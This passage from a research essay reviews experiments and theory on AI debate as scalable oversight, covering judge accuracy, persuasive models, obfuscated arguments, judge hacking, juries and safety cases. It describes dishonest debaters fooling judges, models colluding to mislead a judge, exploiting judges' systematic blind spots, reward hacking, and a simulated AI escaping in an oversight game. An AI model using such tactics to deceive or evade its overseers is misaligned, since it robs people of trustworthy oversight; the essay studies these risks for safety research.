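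A better judge wouldn't necessarily help. For the match between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the second row, the ceiling was 51% when Claude 2.1 judged and 61% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. GPT-4-Turbo's sensitivity as a judge to differences between arguments helped it in self-play, but also makes it more likely to follow a strong debater who is wrong. The weaker judges may still have been no more accurate in practice, since they also respond less to the truth.

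### If only one side trains

The same ceiling applies to trained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues' fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against a version trained only on transcripts. If that figure gives equal weight to debates where the model argued the right answer and debates where it argued the wrong one, the judge would have been right at most 35% of the time when the model was wrong. If arguing the right answer is worth about 210 Elo points, which fits their self-play results, the estimate is 31%.

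When both debaters trained, the judge's accuracy rose four points from roughly 75%. If only the dishonest debater had trained, accuracy would have fallen by at least 40 points. Training debaters to win seems safe only if the honest debater keeps up with the dishonest one.

The DeepMind team's early runs also suggest this. A critic that didn't train was no help against a solver that did. These runs are probably the closest thing to a direct test in training, although nobody had assigned the solver a wrong answer. They are also relevant to a developer that distrusts its newest model and is tempted to use an older, more trusted one as the opponent. The older model might be more honest, but it would also be the weaker debater.

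### A test in which the judge is outclassed

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measured how oversight holds up as the gap between the overseer and the overseen model grows. It treats each kind of oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch something, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In debate, the Guard is the judge and the Houdini argues. Each game pairs one Guard model with one Houdini model, so both debaters are apparently copies of the same model. The debate results therefore seem to test debaters that are stronger or weaker than the judge, not a dishonest debater that is stronger than the honest one.

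Thirteen models played the debate game over three rounds, with 20 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, to measure each model's general ability. They fitted lines for how skill in each role rises with general ability and used them to estimate the overseer's chance of success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead on the leaderboard.

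| Game | What the Guard must do | Skill as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer | Judge improves, debaters stay flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guard improves, Houdini stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

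Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites it as the highest of the four games, but random play almost never wins the other three. The paper also notes that debate's success rate settles near 50% as the gap grows.

I would also not put much weight on the exact figure. The models' leaderboard ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the whole range tested, and the estimate depends on the fitted lines staying straight beyond that range. It also assumes the best number of oversight steps, where a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

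The researchers call the flat line for debaters an expected result of debate's adversarial nature. The formula also predicts it when both sides improve equally and A doesn't change, since D stays at 0. The line therefore suggests that the truth advantage didn't grow with the debaters' ability, but it doesn't show what happens when the dishonest debater is the stronger one.

The same pattern appeared on QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues had found that better debaters made judges more accurate. But with 20 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of around ten points, so this result only weakly contradicts theirs. On BoolQ, a set of questions about short articles, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

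Mafia is the only one of the four games in which a liar faces honest players run by a different model. The villagers argue with the liar and then vote on who it is. General ability helped the villagers more than it helped the liar, which is mildly encouraging for cases where both sides improve. At a 400-point gap, the villagers still lose about six times in seven. But they have no text to quote and no independent judge, so these results are weak evidence of how large a lead a liar would need to win a debate.

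### An honest side that isn't allowed to persuade

The rules or instructions of a debate can also give the liar an advantage. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested an extreme case with TruthfulQA, whose false answers often match common misconceptions. One copy of a model got the correct answer and had to explain it neutrally, without persuasive techniques. Another copy got a false answer and had to defend it forcefully and emotionally, without admitting doubt. A third copy read both arguments and chose an answer.

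For example, one question asks which Spanish football club with "Real" in its name plays in white and black and helped found La Liga. The correct answer is Real Union, but the persuasive debater argues for Real Madrid. Neither side can reply to the other, so the honest debater can't point out that Real Madrid doesn't fit the clue.

Agarwal and Khanna ran this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten word limits, from 30 to 300 words. They measured how often the judge chose the false answer, and also how sure it was. Their main measure is

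confidence in wrong verdicts, added up / confidence in all verdicts, added up

Each confidence is the judge's own rating out of 5 multiplied by the probability that the model gave to its choice. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. If a judge is wrong on 30 of 100 questions, with an average confidence of 0.5 when it is wrong and 0.8 when it is right, the measure is 15 / (15 + 56), or 21%. This is lower than the plain error rate of 30% because the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

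A judge's confidence in its wrong verdicts matters for oversight, because a developer can throw out verdicts that the judge isn't sure about. The judges tended to report less confidence when they were wrong, but not reliably. Phi-4, one of the two largest models, stayed fairly confident in its mistakes.

Even the smallest models could persuade a copy of themselves to accept a false answer, often with high confidence. The judges made the fewest confident mistakes when each side had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out the detail that shows which side is right, and that longer ones give the persuasive side more room for rhetoric. The models differed a lot above 120 words, with Mistral's confident errors climbing again while Phi-4's stayed low.

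Most of the models were also misled more often on ordinary questions than on those that TruthfulQA's creators wrote to trick models. The researchers guess that the judges were less suspicious of ordinary questions, but they didn't test this. Some categories also had few questions.

The experiment shows that a one-sided contest can go badly, but not how much of the damage came from the persuasive style. It didn't include a version in which the honest debater could also argue persuasively, or one with a second turn. Both debaters were the same model, so they were equally able and differed only in their instructions. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, gave both of their debaters the same instructions, partly so that the debate would work when nobody knows which answer is right.

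Still, a milder form of this handicap seems likely in practice. Developers train chatbots to admit uncertainty, and an honest debater that does so in front of a judge who likes confidence will lose some debates it should win. Training both sides to win would probably remove the handicap by teaching the honest debater to overclaim too.

### How often is the truth harder to argue?

Two copies of one model with identical instructions can still be unequally matched on a particular question, because the false answer may be easier to defend. When GPT-4-Turbo debated itself, the judge sided with the copy defending the false answer 24% of the time. Some of these losses were due to the judge's mistakes or poor choices by the honest debater, so they don't show that the truth was harder to argue.

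In their error analysis with human judges, Khan and colleagues found that the correct answer was hard to show with quotations in 26% of wrong debate verdicts. In 14%, it was only implicit in the story, so the judge would have had to make a large inference. A single error could have both labels, so between 26% and 40% of the wrong verdicts had at least one, or about 3% to 5% of all debates.

This probably underestimates how often the truth is harder to argue, since it leaves out debates in which the judge got the answer right anyway. QuALITY is also a favourable test, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions with clear answers. Most questions that people would want an AI's help with don't come with a text that settles them.

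The honest debater can also be the stronger one. Khan and colleagues avoided datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because models often couldn't make a convincing case for the wrong answer and would concede, whereas a long story offers quotations for either side. The honest debater's advantage therefore depends heavily on which questions researchers choose, and results from questions whose wrong answers are hard to defend would make debate look more effective than it is.

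When the debaters are different models, the honest one will often be the weaker. On Jiang and colleagues' expert-level questions, the weaker of the two strong models was the one with the correct answer about 35% of the time, and in those debates the judge would need to side with it. (These models weren't trying to deceive anyone, and a model that is better at science isn't always a better debater.)

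*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work by William Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. The two effects can offset each other when a model criticises a copy of itself, but a smaller model criticising a larger one faces the harder answers without the larger model's skill as a critic.

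An honest debater might also not try to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists as a limitation that its version of debate assumes both sides will compete, when advanced models might collude to deceive the judge. If two copies of a model were both trying to make the false answer win, they would have equal ability, but the copy assigned the true answer could choose weak quotations or leave a lie unchallenged. In the formula this is the same as a large D, and a tournament rating wouldn't reveal it if the models competed properly during the tournament. The experiments in which researchers told a model to mislead the judge don't cover this case either, because the opponent was still trying to win.

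Average accuracy is a poor warning sign because it can rise while accuracy on the hardest questions falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truth advantage is 300 points on 85% of questions and −200 on the other 15%, where the false answer is easier to argue. The judge's accuracy in self-play is then 76%, the same as with a steady advantage of 200. If better debaters increase every advantage by half, whichever side it favours, average accuracy rises to 81%, but accuracy on the difficult 15% falls from 24% to 15%. An obfuscated argument, whose false step the honest debater can't find, would put a question in that group even though the two debaters are identical.

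## What can the results say about debaters far more capable than current models?

The experiments cover a narrow range of debating skill, and their results are consistent with more than one trend in judge accuracy beyond that range. Theoretical results extend to more capable debaters, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about debaters and judges that the experiments barely test.

### How far up the scale the experiments go

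The best debater in Khan and colleagues' study was rated 141 Elo points above plain Claude 2.1, which corresponds to a win rate of about 69% against it. Both models date from 2023. The study therefore shows judge accuracy rising with persuasiveness only up to a debater that would still be expected to lose almost a third of its debates against an ordinary model of its time.

Models have become much better at persuading people since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by a team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body) and elsewhere. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Random members of the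 public shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed. Without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that most of the AI's advantage comes from its ability to deliver a lot of information quickly.

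Policy proposals have no known correct answers, so this study can't show whether the AI moved people toward the truth. Each person also heard only one side, as in consultancy. The study does show that current AI systems are well beyond the human range in at least one kind of persuasion, while the best evidence on debate comes from much weaker systems. The results with limited message length are a little reassuring, since debate experiments usually cap each turn at 150 words or fewer. But a cap also restricts the honest debater, and even the AI with limited message length matched some of the best human debaters in the world.

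### Two curves through the same points

This example starts with the range from GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60, to GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, rated 141. The table uses two invented rules for how the truth advantage depends on a debater's rating E, and converts each into judge accuracy in self-play. Under the first rule, the truth advantage is 100 + 0.7E, which keeps growing as E rises. Under the second, it is 100 + 0.9E − 0.0015E², which grows, levels off and then shrinks.

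| Debater's rating | Accuracy, first rule | Accuracy, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 58% | 56% |
| 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 141 | 76% | 76% |
| 300 | 86% | 79% |
| 500 | 93% | 73% |
| 700 | 97% | 49% |

Up to 141, the two columns differ by at most about one standard error of an accuracy measured on 400 questions, but by 500 they are 20 points apart. A developer without an answer key could not tell the two cases apart, because in both the debater wins more and more often.

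The second curve is more than a theoretical worry, because reward models behave this way. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to play the part of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and then optimised a language model to please the small ones. At first the large model's score rose as well. Later it fell while the small models' scores kept rising, because the language model had begun to exploit the places where the small models were wrong. For best-of-N sampling, the large model's score followed the formula

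d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the language model from its starting point, α is the initial rate of real improvement, and β is the rate at which exploitation reduces that improvement. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. When d is small, the curve is almost a straight line, so it doesn't show where the peak will be.

Best-of-N sampling also can't go very far along such a curve. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for best-of-16 and 2.5 for best-of-32. Reaching a KL divergence of 10 would take roughly 60,000 candidates for every argument.

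Debate might escape this pattern because an opponent can point out a trick to the judge, while a reward model gets no such help. In the Google DeepMind training experiment, a critic held off the fall that Gao and colleagues would predict, but runs of limited length can't show whether the critic prevented the fall or only postponed it.

### What the gains on QuALITY depend on

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate under at least four conditions: the judge could check the evidence, the judge could follow the argument, the models had received honesty training, and the debaters could make the best case for each side. Stronger debaters make all four conditions harder to meet.

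If the judge can't check the evidence, the opponent has to expose every fabrication. Even when the evidence is true, its presentation can mislead the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories in which both sides had to stick to the facts, then reworked one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example with jargon or fallacies. Among 369 human judges, that side gained 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers applied the tricks to right and wrong answers alike, so the advantage goes to whichever side uses them. They had kept only the speeches that changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so tricks selected on models also worked on people. The effects might cancel if both sides used the tricks, but the study didn't test that.

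The honesty condition still affects experiments with recent models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned answer, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same position. A future debater with no reluctance to argue for false answers would defend them better, and nobody knows how much of the truth advantage would remain.

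A judge also has to be able to follow the debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2019 argument by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. The results from the Claude Opus 4.5 debates fit this. Three small open models became less accurate after reading the debates, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash, which was already right 93% of the time before any debate, gained only three points, which could be chance.

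The team suggests that debate may work best when the judge is moderately less capable than the debaters, although it didn't vary the capability gap directly. If that is right, better debaters would help a given judge only until the gap became too large, as in the second curve.

The last condition concerns how well the debaters argue. When honest debaters lost on QuALITY, it was mostly because they chose poor evidence. More skilled debaters would probably avoid this, since a careful reader can find the decisive passage in a short story. In other subjects, even the most skilled honest debater may not be able to find the flaw in a false argument.

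### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting game from 2018, Alice could not win with a false total because Bob, who was assumed to have unlimited computing power, could always say which half of her count was wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes pointed out that when both debaters have the same limited computing power, the dishonest one can use little computation to produce an argument that the honest one lacks the computing power to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

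Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. A computer can show in moments that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. Alice then splits her claim into a thousand smaller ones by dividing the range from 2 to the number's square root into a thousand equal parts and claiming that each part contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this, but to say which one he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that for a number this size.

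If Bob guesses, he is right one time in a thousand, and he has to guess again whenever Alice splits the range further. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and she doesn't need to. The judge hears Bob insist that Alice's argument has a flaw but fail to say where, and a dishonest Bob would do the same if her argument were sound.

In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test, but most subjects have no such test. The problem also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments with people who debated physics questions. Michael and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which judges report probabilities and stay near 50% when a debate leaves them confused. A well-calibrated judge would then avoid being confidently wrong, and debate would remain useful on other questions. The drawback is that the judge gives no useful training signal on the questions where the debaters are hardest to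 check. A judge calibrated on today's debaters may also be poorly calibrated on better ones.

#### Letting the honest debater estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick an estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example with the large number, Bob would give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can't gain by disputing any of these estimates, because she doesn't know where the factor is.

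This works only when the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Alice's argument about the large number is unstable, since one false claim in a thousand overturns it. An honest argument with a thousand steps that all have to hold is just as unstable, so the protocol can't rely on it either. The restriction is reasonable for subjects where each step depends on fuzzy human judgement, but it is a serious limitation in subjects such as mathematics, where long chains of exact steps are normal.

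*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lists two further weaknesses of the earlier guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest on a few. It also ensures only that some winning reply exists for each way Alice might cheat, and the right reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect that kind of equilibrium to be harder to train models toward than one in which honest play is best whatever the opponent does.

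Their own protocol achieves the stronger kind on every question for the same class of problems. Their example is a claim that everyone agrees to accept if most papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 are sound and support her. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single bad one may be enough to make her argument fail, and Bob would probably miss it. The new rule lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to one error, and Alice then loses.

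Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when two thirds of the papers are on Alice's side. At each step, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false claim. If the argument is three levels deep, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, and about a 99% chance of catching at least one in 300 separate debates. Checking everything would take almost a million judgements (99 × 99 × 99).

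They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if nothing is known about the judge except its answers to questions. All earlier theoretical work on debate treated the judge this way, so further progress requires assuming something about how people judge.

None of the experiments on persuasion used these protocols. Their debaters wrote free-form speeches, in which a more persuasive debater can make an obfuscated argument without breaking any rule.

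### A judge who is wrong in predictable places

These protocols treat the judge's answers to the small questions at the end of a debate as correct. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* examines what happens when some of those answers are wrong. Random mistakes are easy to handle by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. Systematic mistakes are harder because the judge gives the same wrong answer every time.

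The post's starting assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Even an ε of 1% may not be safe, because the debaters choose which questions reach the judge. If an argument could end in any of 300 small questions and the judge has an independent 1% chance of being wrong on each, there is about a 95% chance that the judge is wrong on at least one, and a skilled dishonest debater will steer toward it. A judge who is right on 99% of the questions people normally meet could be wrong on most of the ones that well-trained debaters choose.

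Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, as summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They want protocols to hold up against the worst claims a debater could reach, not only against typical ones. In nearly all the experiments on persuasion, researchers picked the question and assigned both answers, so debaters had little freedom to steer toward the judge's weak spots. The measured accuracy therefore reflects typical cases more than the worst ones.

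UK AISI proposes letting Bob mark the judge as unreliable on up to a fraction ε of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win only if her argument would still hold whichever set of questions of that size the judge got wrong.

Two readers raised serious objections. One pointed out that the questions relevant to a claim are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might veto all of them and Alice could never win. Another asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. UK AISI replied that teams with more time and expertise could estimate it in some cases. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the protocol became useless for its purpose, then lower it slightly. The post admits that this second method "isn't amazing", since it bases ε on how large it can be while the protocol stays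 useful, rather than on how often judges are wrong.

#### Would a jury help?

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk, since a debater would have to find an error that most of the jurors share. This depends on the jurors making different mistakes. Pooling verdicts helped human judges but has helped models much less.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested how well juries of small models could judge whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three 89.61%. If three equally good judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, so adding jurors barely improved accuracy.

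The 2026 debates judged by language models gave similar results. Seven judges did no better than three, and when all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion slightly lowered their accuracy. Discussion helped panels of seven that mixed models from several companies, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those jurors also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the improvement can't be credited to the mix of models alone. Debate training would reward a debater for finding a blind spot the jurors share, so jurors would have to differ in the errors a debater could exploit, which nobody can check without an answer key.

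### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might use debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a given system is safe in a given setting. The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does great harm and the overall rate of mistakes matters.

UK AISI summarises the argument in two steps. The first is outer alignment, where the training reward favours the behaviour that developers want. To achieve this, debate also needs a guarantee that training explores enough, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. The second is inner alignment, where the model learns that behaviour. For this, the sketch relies on continued training during use, so that the reward corrects the model when it starts to behave badly.

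Exploration matters because training can reward only what the model tries. A model that never tried the most convincing honest arguments, whether through bad luck or on purpose, would settle on a strategy that only looks like the best one. The DeepMind team's solver and critic seemed to settle, but two players can settle on strategies that are far from the best.

Good human input means that people, or models that imitate them, reliably reward right answers to the questions that the debates put to them. In experiments, human judges did well on QuALITY debates but were susceptible to the rhetorical tricks in the detective stories. Nobody chose either set of questions by letting trained debaters look for the judges' weak points.

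More accurate judges in self-play would make every part of this argument more plausible, but wouldn't establish any of it. Even if judge accuracy on QuALITY rose perfectly as debaters became more persuasive, that wouldn't address the obfuscated arguments problem, because the stories are short enough that an honest debater with the text can find anything in them.

### Can each generation judge the next?

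One optimistic argument is that far more capable debaters will not face today's judges. Developers can use each generation of models to judge the next, so the gap between judge and debater would stay about as wide as the gap between two releases, and the experiments would need to hold only for gaps of that size. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes this as a natural way for development to proceed. The paper also argues that debate has an advantage over other remedies for reward hacking because the critic is the new model itself, so the judge's help improves along with the model being judged.

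Some evidence suggests that debate and critique can help a judge supervise a more capable model. The DeepMind judge was weaker than the solver it supervised, and when the researchers widened that gap, an extra rebuttal made up for most of the loss in accuracy. A critic also helped Claude Opus 4.5 judge its successor, Opus 4.6. Elasky and colleagues, who ran that test, report that as models became more capable, judges tended to check a critic's claims themselves rather than just defer to them.

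But a small gap wasn't always enough. Two of their five original pairs of models gained nothing from debate, Claude Sonnet 4 judged no better after reading Claude Opus 4.5's debates, and the DeepMind critic overwhelmed its judge until the researchers limited its words. Each new generation of models may need its own such limits, and developers would have to find them without known correct answers to show when the judge was failing.

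Errors can also build up even if the gap between judge and debaters stays bounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of training teaches the new model to be confidently wrong on another 2% of questions, and that the next judge inherits these errors and approves them. After ten generations, the models would be wrong on about 18% of questions, although no judge was ever far behind its debaters. With the same gap, the share would settle at about 2% if checks from outside the chain of models, such as experiments, proofs or people, corrected half of the accumulated errors in every generation.

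Models from one company probably share many blind spots, as the judges in *SLMJury* did, which would make inherited errors harder to notice. People don't improve with each model release, so any human who checks the latest judge falls further behind it. The DeepMind experiment tested one step of such a chain, with one judge and one new model, and the judge had not been trained through debate.
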